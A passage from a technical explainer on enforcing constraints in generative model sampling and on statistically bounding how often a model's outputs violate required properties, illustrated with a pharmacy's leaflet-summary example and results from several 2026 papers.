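*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example with binary strings of length five. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model gives these 17 strings equal probabilities, so each should appear once in 17 draws on average. But a masked sampler picks 0 as the first digit half the time and can then only add more zeros, so it returns 00000 in half of its draws.

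To sample from the conditional distribution, the sampler would have to weight each token by the chance of a valid ending:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{valid})\;\propto\; q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,V(y_{\le t}),$$

where $V$ is the probability that the model, continuing from this point, finishes with a valid string. Masking replaces $V$ with 1 wherever it is positive. In the example with A and B, $V$ is 0.01 after A. Computing $V$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical. Guo and colleagues' correction for diffusion models relies on the same kind of probability.

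Grammar-aligned sampling methods aim to sample from the conditional distribution. One of them, ASAp, improves its estimates of $V$ as it draws more strings. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to the current output and accepts or rejects it so that the distribution of outputs gradually approaches the desired one. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a correction that uses the parser and takes less computation.

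*GrammarRL* (September 2026) instead fine-tunes the model inside the masked decoder, with rewards for complete strings and the usual KL penalty. Training can then make a first token less likely if the strings that begin with it score badly. The aim is a high reward, so the result need not match the original model's conditional distribution.

### Filling in a table backwards

Masking is harder when the constraint concerns something the sampler chooses late. *JANUS* (Racicot, 2026) addresses this for tabular data. Suppose a table has columns for age, education, income and loan decision, and a user wants only rows with approved loans. An ordinary sampler draws the columns in that order and may draw a refusal at the end.

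JANUS divides each numerical column into bins, 50 by default, that hold equal numbers of training rows. It arranges the columns in a graph without loops and fits a decision tree to predict each column from its parents in the graph. It generates each row in two passes.

1. The backward pass starts with the constrained columns furthest down the graph. It sets the probabilities of forbidden bins to zero, rescales the others and draws a value. It then finds the branches of the tree that predict this value and draws the parents from the training data stored there.
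2. The forward pass fills in the remaining columns in the usual order, again with forbidden bins masked.

If a column has several constrained children, the sampler keeps only the values compatible with all of them. Racicot states that every row then satisfies all the constraints with probability one, provided that at least one valid row has positive probability and each parent with several constrained children has a value compatible with them all.

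These conditions don't rule out dead ends. Suppose an end date must be later than a start date. If the sampler draws the earliest possible end date first, no start date is left, although many valid rows exist. JANUS can also produce invalid values because it compares two columns by the centres of their bins, then draws the actual values from anywhere within those bins. If the first value must exceed the second, bins of 40–60 and 45–53 pass because their centres are 50 and 49. The drawn values could still be 42 and 52, unless the program checks them again.

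Racicot ran 523 experiments on synthetic data from known equations, so that rejection sampling from those equations could supply the correct conditional distribution. JANUS had a satisfaction rate of 1.00. Its overall score, the satisfaction rate times the average of two fidelity measures, was 0.939, compared with 0.990 for the known equations. DCM, TVAE and CTGAN also had satisfaction rates of 1.00 but scored between 0.858 and 0.916. JANUS was better than these three methods in fidelity and speed, and DCM, the closest in score, took about 30 times as long.

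In a separate test on ten-column data, Racicot removed the part of the tree-building rule that groups similar parent values, and the satisfaction rate fell to 0.72. The stated conditions don't include this rule, so the guarantee depends on more than those conditions.

In Racicot's tests, as the share of constrained columns rose from 10% to 50%, the share of rejected rows rose from 48% to 94%, and the speed advantage of backward filling over rejection grew from 3.8 times to 49.6 times.

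### Moving a sample onto the permitted set

Suppose the total mass in a simulated flow must equal a given number. A model with continuous outputs will almost never hit that number exactly, so rejection sampling would never return anything. Projection instead moves the sample to the nearest permitted point. It needs a formula for how far the sample violates the constraint, and usually that formula's derivatives.

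For an upper limit, projection replaces any larger value with the limit. For a curved set, the Gauss–Newton method approximates the constraint by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on that surface, and repeats. If a point must lie at distance 1 from the origin and starts at 1.05, one step brings it to 1.0012 and a second to 1.0000007.

Projection can satisfy the constraint and still ruin the output. Gadginmath and colleagues tested a method that projects at every step, with the constraint that the lower third of bedroom images be close to black. The images met the constraint, but the lower third looked like a strip of black tape. Projection onto a complicated set can also be slow, because each projection requires solving an optimisation problem.

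Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, avoid projecting at every step. Their time $t$ runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished sample, which must satisfy $g(x)=0$. A simple penalty adds a pull towards the permitted set:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v(x,t)-c\,J^{\top}g(x),$$

where $v$ is the model's direction, $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ and $c$ is the strength of the pull. If $g(x)=x$ and the model pushes with $v=1$, the two forces balance at $x=1/c$. With $c=10$, a violation of 0.1 remains. A larger $c$ reduces it but makes the equation stiff, meaning that the sampler needs very small steps to solve it accurately.

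Kurtz and Davydov add a multiplier $\lambda$, much like the multipliers used in training, except that this one changes while the sampler produces a single output:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=v(x,t)-J^{\top}\lambda-c\,J^{\top}g(x),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\frac{g(x)}{(1-t)^2}.$$

The multiplier starts at zero and accumulates the violation, so its effect on the sample grows as long as the sample violates the constraint. The denominator speeds up this growth near the end of sampling.

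They prove that the violation shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 1, at least as fast as a constant times $(1-t)^{\alpha}$. The theorem assumes the following:

- The constraint function is smooth, and its derivatives and the model's directions stay bounded.
- The constraints stay independent of one another along the path.
- The path exists up to $t=1$ and stays in a bounded region.
- The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ stays close to a fixed matrix along the whole path.

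The last condition always holds for linear constraints, but it can be very restrictive for curved ones. One of their tests requires points in the plane to lie on a circle of radius 1. Inserting this constraint into the condition shows that the starting noise must lie between about 0.85 and 1.14 from the centre. Only about 17% of random starting points do, so the theorem doesn't cover most samples in this test.

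The guaranteed rate is also slow. For a single linear constraint with $JJ^{\top}=1$, $\alpha$ is about 0.28. A sampler with 100 steps stops at $t=0.99$, where $(1-t)^{\alpha}$ is still about 0.28. In averages over 20 samples per problem, Kurtz and Davydov therefore get their smallest violations from two optional Gauss–Newton steps at the end.

| Problem | Violation with penalty only | Violation with dual flow | Violation with dual flow and final projection | Time per sample | Time for alternative method |
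|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a circle | 0.036 | 0.0026 | 0.00000003 | 8 ms | 43 ms (projection) |
| Handwritten digits with the top half fixed | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.00000007 | 186 ms | 225 ms (projection) |
| Path around six obstacles | 0.0059 | 0.0002 | 0.000016 | 49 ms | 3,909 ms (barrier) |
| Hopping robot with a height limit | 0.0062 | 0.00067 | 0.000000006 | 136 ms | 4,494 ms (barrier) |

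The multiplier reduced the violation by a factor of 7 to 30 compared with the penalty alone, with almost no extra computation. The final projection reduced it to rounding error except on the obstacle course, where at least one of the 20 paths still cut slightly into an obstacle. The program checked only 90 points along each path, so it could also have missed a collision between those points. Kurtz and Davydov report average violations but not the share of samples that passed.

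The robot and obstacle problems have inequality constraints. Kurtz and Davydov extend the theorem to such constraints by adding another variable, but their experiments use a simplified version without this variable, and they leave the full convergence analysis of that version to future work. Their theorem concerns only whether a sample is permitted, and they do not claim that the samples follow the conditional distribution.

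### Tightening the permitted region

Gadginmath and colleagues apply small corrections throughout sampling. They describe the permitted set with a barrier function $H(x)$, which is nonnegative exactly when $x$ is permitted. Sampling starts from noise, which is almost never permitted, so they add an allowance $\varepsilon(t)$ that starts large enough to admit the noise and falls to zero by the end. The sampler must keep $\tilde H=H+\varepsilon$ nonnegative throughout.

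Suppose a number must end at 1 or below, and its initial noise value is 5. With $H(x)=1-x$, the starting value of $H$ is −4. An allowance of 4.1 sets the first upper limit at 5.1, and the limit then falls to 1.

Time runs down to zero here, as in the earlier formula for diffusion models. At each step of size $\Delta$, the sampler draws the fresh noise first and works out the move $d$ that the model would make on its own. It then adds a correction $u$, so that the new sample is $x+d+\Delta u$. The theorem requires that at every step

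$$\tilde H_{\text{new}}\ge(1-\alpha\Delta)\,\tilde H_{\text{old}},\qquad \alpha\Delta\le 1,$$

where $\alpha>0$ limits how fast the sample may approach the edge. The proof is short. The value of $\tilde H$ starts at zero or above, and multiplying it by a factor that isn't negative can't make it negative. At the end the allowance is zero, so $H$ itself is zero or positive. This holds for every possible draw of the noise and for permitted sets of any shape.

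The sampler usually can't solve this condition directly, because $H$ may be curved. It uses a straight-line approximation of $H$ and solves a quadratic program, which looks for the smallest correction that satisfies a linear condition:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\,\nabla H(x)\cdot u\ \ge\ r,$$

$$r=\delta-\alpha\Delta\tilde H-\nabla H(x)\cdot d .$$

Here $\nabla H$ points in the direction in which $H$ rises fastest, and $\delta$ is how much the allowance falls in this step. If $r$ is zero or negative, the model's own move is acceptable and $u=0$. Otherwise the solution is $u=r\,\nabla H/(\Delta\|\nabla H\|^2)$, as long as $\nabla H$ isn't zero.

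The theorem applies to the exact condition, not to the approximation that the program enforces. In the image and robot experiments, $H$ was a tolerance minus a sum of squares. A straight-line approximation always overestimates such a function, so every error is in the unsafe direction. In runs that started from the same noise, the largest error at a single step ranged from 5.81 to 22.69, depending on how the allowance was reduced, compared with a final tolerance of 0.005. Gadginmath and colleagues say that safety margins absorb these errors in practice, but they don't prove a limit on the accumulated error.

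Their report of 100% satisfaction therefore rests on experiments, not on the theorem. In the image test, a 50 × 70 pixel patch of a bedroom picture had to match a given window. They generated 500 images with each of four allowance schedules, using 200 steps per image, and the corrections added about 13% to the running time. They also ran 100 episodes in which a simulated robot pushed a block and had to move smoothly. The original sampler broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected one never did. The robot did its task equally well, with a mean reward of 0.92, but each sample took 63 milliseconds instead of 47.

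To measure the effect on image quality, Gadginmath and colleagues masked the window and compared the rest of the picture with 500 images from the original sampler. The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images, was about 47 for all four schedules. The similar results across schedules show only that the choice of schedule makes little difference, though the researchers conclude from them that quality is preserved. They give no FID between two sets of original images for comparison, and small samples inflate this measure.

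The kernel inception distance, which doesn't have this bias, was about five standard errors above zero, so the rest of the picture did change. Some change is legitimate, because rooms that contain this window differ from other rooms. A comparison with unconstrained images can't separate that effect from distortion.

The method failed in Stable Diffusion, which samples in a compressed space and then decodes the result into an image. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. Barriers made from learned classifiers also failed sometimes, because the classifiers passed unsafe samples. Interactions between constraints can cause problems too. When Kurtz and Davydov tested an earlier barrier method, its quadratic program had no solution at some point in every example. They had to relax the program, after which some paths hit obstacles and some runs crashed.

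### Valid outputs and realistic outputs

The smallest correction that makes an output valid often leaves it on the edge of the permitted set. When Gadginmath and colleagues generated paths of a chaotic system, the example they plotted ended almost exactly at the limit of its tolerance.

They also state a bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and original distributions, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose a single step adds standard Gaussian noise to zero, and values above 1 are forbidden. The smallest correction moves every value above 1 to 1, so about 16% of outputs equal 1. The original model has zero probability of producing exactly 1, so the KL divergence is infinite, but the bound gives 0.04. The proof treats the noise as known when the sampler chooses the correction, but as random when it compares the two distributions.

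*Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) measures how badly this piling up can distort data. In a table of taxi trips, every drop-off must come after the pick-up. A clamp repairs an invalid trip by moving the drop-off to just after the pick-up, so if half the generated trips were invalid, half of all trips would last almost no time after the repair. When the clamp is also active during training, training does little to push the generator toward realistic durations, and nearly every trip can end up with its drop-off just after the pick-up.

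Their alternative generates the pick-up time and a positive duration, then adds them to get the drop-off time. Every trip is valid, and the model can learn the durations like any other quantity. They compared the methods on four datasets of taxi trips and chemical properties, with ten training runs each. Both methods produced only valid rows. They then compared the real and generated distributions of the gap between the constrained values, such as the trip duration, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was between 0.57 and 1.00 for the clamp and between 0.04 and 0.10 for their method. The usual comparison of columns one at a time did not reveal the problem, and the clamp even scored better on it for two of the chemical datasets.

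Clamping did the most damage when the gap was tiny compared with the values, as with two nearly equal molecular energies. With larger gaps, it often worked well. On one loan dataset, clamping gave a distance of 0.13, while generating every gap separately gave 0.66, because a smooth increment can't reproduce a gap that often has exactly the same value. Upreti and Belle therefore choose between the two methods for each variable. Their construction covers only linear constraints.

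How much fidelity matters depends on the use. A robot that needs one path around an obstacle can use any valid one, but a planner who estimates journey times from synthetic taxi trips needs realistic durations. Rejection sampling gives the planner the model's own distribution of valid trips, including any errors, so if the model's valid trips last 20% too long, the accepted trips will too.

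## Estimating satisfaction rates from samples

After training a model towards a threshold or correcting its samples, a developer must still measure how often the finished outputs violate each property. The developer can generate outputs and count the violations or, for short texts, add up the probabilities that the model assigns to violating outputs. Both methods apply to one fixed model, so the estimate needs a further correction if the developer picks the best of many tested models. Both also assume that the checker is right and the inputs don't change.

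### A test without violations

Suppose the pharmacy draws $n$ leaflets at random from those it hands out, generates one summary of each and finds no wrong dose. If the violation rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. For 299 summaries and a violation rate of 1%, the probability is 4.95%, and it is lower for higher rates.

The pharmacy can therefore adopt the rule that 299 clean summaries mean a violation rate of at most 1%. If the true rate is above 1%, the rule leads to this wrong conclusion less than 5% of the time. If the true rate is 1% or less, the conclusion is correct. The rule thus has a confidence level of 95%. In general, if the pharmacy accepts an error probability of $\alpha$, the upper bound after $n$ clean outputs is

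$$p_U=1-\alpha^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$ for $\alpha=0.05$. To support a rate of at most $b$, the test needs $n\ge \ln\alpha/\ln(1-b)$ clean outputs. That is 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for the one-in-a-million rate that a chain handing out 10,000 summaries would want. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this type of bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

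Kaur also asks how well a clean test, one that finds no violations, can distinguish a given violation rate from half that rate. A clean test of 458 outputs shifts the odds tenfold in favor of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. With at most 100,000 outputs, a clean test can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

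### Allowing for some violations

A model that meets the requirement can easily fail a test that allows no violations. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 outputs without a violation. A larger test can allow a few violations and still support the same 1% bound.

The method for this is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the test finds $k$ violations in $n$ outputs, the upper bound is the rate $p_U$ at which a result this good or better would have probability $\alpha$:

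$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

For $k=0$ this reduces to the formula for a clean test. The table shows how many outputs are needed for a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, and how often a good model would pass.

| Violations allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
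| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and allows an error of $\alpha/2$ at each end. For three wrong doses in 1,000 summaries, it gives a range from 0.06% to 0.87%. Its upper bound is weaker than the one-sided bound. After 299 clean outputs it is 1.23%, and lowering it to 1% takes 368 clean outputs.

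The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare violations. With three violations in 1,000 outputs, it extends below zero. When a test of any size finds no violations, the interval contains only zero, as if the test had proved that violations never occur. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

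### Several properties at once

If the pharmacy tests ten properties and each test has a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the ten tests, so each uses $\alpha=0.005$. By the union bound, all ten conclusions then hold together with 95% confidence, however the properties are related. A bound of 1% now requires 528 clean outputs instead of 299, but the pharmacy can use the same 528 outputs for all ten tests.

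Ten separate bounds of 1% guarantee only that at most 10% of outputs violate at least one property. The pharmacy can get a stronger result from a smaller test by counting an output as a failure if it violates any of the ten. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. If 299 outputs all pass, the joint violation rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The same bound holds for each property, since no single violation rate can exceed the joint rate.

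The joint test is less useful when the properties have different limits. Suppose 90 of 3,000 summaries are too long and none has a wrong dose. Any valid upper bound on the joint failure rate is above 3%, which is of little use for the dose. If the pharmacy instead bounds each property separately, allowing each bound half the permitted chance of error, it can conclude that at most about 3.7% of summaries are too long and at most 0.12% have a wrong dose.

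### Repeated outputs for the same prompt

So far, each summary has come from a freshly drawn leaflet. It is often easier to draw 300 leaflets and generate ten summaries of each, but these 3,000 summaries aren't independent draws from the pharmacy's whole workload, because several summaries of a confusing leaflet are likely to be wrong.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts:

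$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V_x)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $V_x$ is the violation rate for prompt $x$ and $p$ is the average of these rates. With $m$ outputs per prompt, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent outputs by the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces this factor, the design effect, to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. For ten outputs per prompt and $\rho=0.5$, this is

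$$\frac{3{,}000}{1+9\times 0.5}\approx 545 .$$

More summaries of the same leaflets would add little, because the effective sample size can never exceed $300/0.5=600$.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation was 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt, so 2,400 outputs gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The same problem arises when test questions share a passage of text, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error.

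The effective sample size is only a rough guide when violations are rare. Suppose the model gets the dose wrong half the time when it summarizes 2% of the leaflets, and never for the others. The overall violation rate is 1% and $\rho$ is about 0.5. The chance that all 3,000 summaries are correct is 0.23%, compared with 0.42% for 545 independent summaries and practically zero for 3,000 independent ones.

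A clean test also gives no estimate of $\rho$, because its results don't vary. The library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated outputs by resampling whole groups. This works when there are some failures, but resampling a clean test only produces more clean tests. The pharmacy can avoid guessing $\rho$ by counting leaflets instead of summaries. If all ten summaries pass for each of 300 leaflets, with 95% confidence at most 1% of leaflets would produce a violation in ten tries, and the overall violation rate can't be higher than that. Treating the 3,000 summaries as independent would give a bound of 0.1%, and assuming $\rho=0.5$ would give 0.55%.

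If the pharmacy hands out only those 300 leaflets, equally often, all 3,000 summaries count as separate samples, because the leaflets are the whole population and only the model's outputs are random. The probability of a clean test is the product of $(1-V_x)^{10}$ over the leaflets, which is never larger than $(1-p)^{3000}$, so the bound of 0.1% on the average rate is valid. In its guidance AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The violation rate for any one leaflet could still be much higher than the average, since ten clean summaries of a leaflet only support an upper bound of 26% on its rate.

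The decoding rule also affects the estimate. Under greedy decoding, the ten summaries of a leaflet would be identical, so nine would add no information. If the deployed system samples at some temperature, the test has to sample at the same temperature. Nazeri and colleagues gave a model the same prompt at two temperatures and observed no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If the system redraws failed summaries, as in rejection sampling, the pharmacy should test the summaries that would reach patients, not the first drafts.

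### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the pharmacy finds one violation in its first 299 summaries. It might continue to 473, then 628 and 773, stopping as soon as the result meets one of the rows in the table. A model with a violation rate just above 1% would pass at one of these four points about 11% of the time, not 5%. If the pharmacy instead allows itself five attempts to find no violations in 299 new summaries, the model would pass about 22% of the time.

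If the pharmacy checks its results repeatedly and stops once they look good enough, each extra look raises the chance that it stops on a lucky sample. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. The simplest remedy is to choose the size and stick to it. If the pharmacy wants four looks, it can divide the permitted error among them, but it would then need 437 summaries with no failures to stop at the first look.

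It can also keep a score that allows it to look after every summary. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by $0.999/0.99\approx 1.009$, and each violation multiplies it by $0.001/0.01=0.1$. These factors compare how well a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1% explain the result. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.999}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.1=1,$$

and if the true rate is higher, the average factor is below 1. A score that can't go negative and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The pharmacy can therefore stop whenever the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This takes 332 clean summaries, and each violation adds about 254 more.

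Statisticians call such scores e-values. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* and *CELEUS* (2026) use them to build intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops. CELEUS chooses test items from a fixed pool, and it reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer items than the methods it was compared with.

Some intervals of this kind are very inefficient for rare violations. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the half-width

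$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error. With $\delta=0.05$ and no violations at all, it takes about 32,300 outputs to bring the upper bound down to 1%. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much variation as there would be at a rate of 50%. (The half-width also shrinks slightly too fast to hold at all sample sizes for rates near 50%, but this makes no practical difference when violations are rare.)

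*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible violation rates and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution doesn't depend on why the test stopped. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, 298 outputs without a violation leave a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. This probability depends on the prior being reasonable, and it doesn't limit how often a model with a rate just above 1% would pass if the tester could stop at will. The approach can also fail if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence which items come next. The order of items matters too, and the evaluation software Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default.

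### Writing the test as a program

Every sampling bound depends on exactly how the tester draws prompts, runs the model and judges the answers. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, developed a programming language for writing this down. A Lumos program describes a distribution of prompts, and running it repeatedly produces the independent results that a confidence bound needs. One of their programs tests whether a model that reads images knows when a car should brake:

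1. The program starts from a graph whose nodes stand for things such as the car, a road barrier, an empty road and rain.
2. It randomly puts either a barrier or an empty road ahead of the car.
3. A driving simulator turns the scene into an image.
4. The model receives the image and the question whether the car needs to stop.
5. The program compares the answer with the correct one, which it knows from the graph, and records a pass or a failure.
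6. After 200 runs, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

The runs are independent only if each begins from the same state. Outside tools must carry nothing over from one run to the next, and their behaviour must not change during the test. For example, a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each run. Lumos can't check these conditions, so the programmer has to ensure them.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with greedy decoding. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

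| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? (always yes) | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? (depends on the scene) | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? (always no) | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns fell from 83.2% in clear weather to 6.0% in rain. The wrong answers advised against a turn that was possible, with poor visibility given as the reason in the example shown, though Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure. LLaVA's braking errors look more dangerous, since one output described the road as clear when a barrier stood directly ahead.

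Each interval has its own 5% chance of error, so the confidence that all twelve are correct is much lower than 95%. At least two intervals are narrower than 200 results allow, and no whole number of results out of 200 gives 83.2%, so the sample sizes may have varied. The 3–10% interval does match 12 correct answers out of 200.

### Adding up token probabilities

When answers are short, sampling wastes effort by drawing the same ones repeatedly. If a language model's token probabilities are available, a program can compute the exact probability of each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The program can explore the branches, check whether each finished answer has the required property, and add up the probabilities of those that do.

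Suppose the explored answers hold 95% of the probability, and those that violate the property hold 0.2%. If all the unexplored answers pass, the violation rate is 0.2%. If they all fail, it is 5.2%. The true rate must lie between the two:

$$0.2\%\;\le\;p\;\le\;0.2\%+5\%=5.2\% .$$

This interval has no confidence level because nothing was sampled, and further exploration can only narrow it. It holds for one prompt, one set of model weights and one decoding rule.

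Wadhwa and colleagues wrote a program, BEAVER, that always extends the most probable unfinished answer. They prove that no other order resolves every answer above a given probability in fewer runs of the network. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if the program could prove that fewer than 90% of the model's responses would pass. On a test for toxic language, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that sampled answers and added up their probabilities, and used less than a quarter of the computation.

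Proving a prompt safe is harder, because BEAVER must find passing answers that together have at least 90% of the probability. For code completion with Qwen3-4B, it proved 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. On the toxicity test, the same model's average pass rate was between 68.4% and 90.8%, a wide range for answers of at most 32 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to estimate the share of prompts that are risky. They drew prompts at random, counted those that BEAVER proved risky and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval. In a test for leaked email addresses, at least 42% of prompts were risky for every model, with 95% confidence. They counted undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share could be higher.

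Chaudhary and colleagues ran a similar privacy test, combining BEAVER with Lumos. For Qwen3-4B, the average probability of not revealing an address was between 52% and 76% across everything the model could produce at temperature 1. When they instead sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default decoding, the interval was 94–99%. The first range is more relevant when users control the decoding settings, and the second when a service fixes them.

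### Finding a violation that sampling misses

Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but specifically for violations. They first compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless responses. The search then favours probable branches whose activity resembles that of the harmful responses. Even if this guidance is wrong, the probability of any violation found is still a valid lower bound on the violation rate. The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever text follows.

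In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was prompted for the ingredients of an explosive, and its answers were checked against a short list of forbidden terms. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no violations and bounded the violation rate between 0 and 5.2%. The search raised the lower bound to about 0.00004%. For another model, 1,000 tokens allowed only about a dozen sampled answers, so the upper bound was 26%.

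The search proves that a violation is possible, which a sample without violations can't do. It doesn't lower the upper bound, so it can't show that a model is safe. Nazeri and colleagues tested a few individual prompts and left distributions of prompts to future work.

### Perfect accuracy and unexplored probability

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) used the tree to examine a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and outputs a sequence of operations, which should begin with one that shapes the part and end with any finishing steps. The researchers kept tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, dropped paths once their total probability fell below 0.01%, and stopped each path at 20 tokens.

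With greedy decoding, a version of the model trained on 15% of the data produced the correct plan for all 5,488 parts in the test set. On average, however, the plans that the search kept held only 90.7% of the probability. Sampling would sometimes produce plans from the other 9.3%, which greedy decoding never selects.

On average, between 0 and 9.3% of sampled plans are misordered, because none of the plans that the search kept had its operations in the wrong order and nobody checked the rest. Spieker and colleagues also counted the parts for which they could prove that at least 90% of sampled plans were in the right order. This was 57.6% of parts for the version trained on 15% of the data, 97.1% for 30% and 100% for 50%. All three versions had 100% accuracy.

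These proofs also depend on the temperature. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, the researchers could prove the 90% level for at least 97% of parts at temperatures up to 1, but for far fewer at 1.3. A higher temperature spreads probability over more plans, so the search leaves more of it unchecked. The number of parts with a proof can therefore drop even if the model misorders no more plans.

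### Limits of scale

The intervals became much wider when Spieker and colleagues applied their method to a model that writes molecules as text, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. For the 90 prompts where the search found at least one valid molecule, finished strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average, and valid molecules for 8.4%. About two thirds of the finished strings, by probability, were therefore invalid. The search left the other three quarters of the probability unexplored, so the true share of valid molecules could be anywhere from 8.4% to about 84%. For the other 110 prompts, the search found no valid molecule. Building and checking the tree took almost nine minutes per prompt on a laptop.

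BEAVER can't give useful bounds for longer texts. If the most probable token has a probability of 90% at every step of a 400-token summary, the most probable summary has a probability of about $5\times 10^{-19}$. A program could check billions of summaries and still leave almost all the probability unexplored, so the violation rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. BEAVER also needs the model's full token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide, and its bounds apply only at temperature 1.

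The pharmacy could still use token probabilities for part of its problem. If every summary opens with a short dose sentence, a program can explore most of the possible sentences for each leaflet and bound the probability that the opening dose is wrong. The pharmacy has to rely on samples to check for plain language and invented claims, because these depend on the whole text.

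## Accepting or rejecting a trained model

The bounds from sampling apply to a model that the developer fixed before the test. But developers usually save several versions during training, try different prompts and temperatures, and keep whichever does best.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose the pharmacy has 20 candidate models, each of which gets the dose wrong in just over 1% of summaries. A test that requires 299 summaries without an error wrongly accepts such a model about 5% of the time. If the pharmacy runs this test on all 20 and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

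$$1-0.9505^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

The pharmacy would then keep the model that passed and claim 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. Candidates from the same training run tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of a false pass. That chance would be about 5% if all the results were identical, but it could be as high as 99% without any assumption about how the results are related.

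The winner's measured error rate is also lower, on average, than its true error rate, because choosing the lowest measured rate favors candidates with lucky samples. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true error rate of 2%, and the pharmacy checks 300 summaries from each. There is a 71% chance that at least one candidate makes two errors or fewer, a measured rate of 0.67% or less.

The Bonferroni correction limits each of the 20 tests to a 0.25% chance of error. To pass, each candidate needs 597 clean summaries, or nearly 12,000 in all. The pharmacy can then choose any model that passes.

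Choosing one model first and testing only that one requires fewer summaries. The pharmacy could compare the candidates on 100 summaries each, pick one, and then generate 299 new summaries with it, for a total of 2,299. Because the new summaries played no part in the choice, the chance of wrongly accepting the chosen model is at most 5%.

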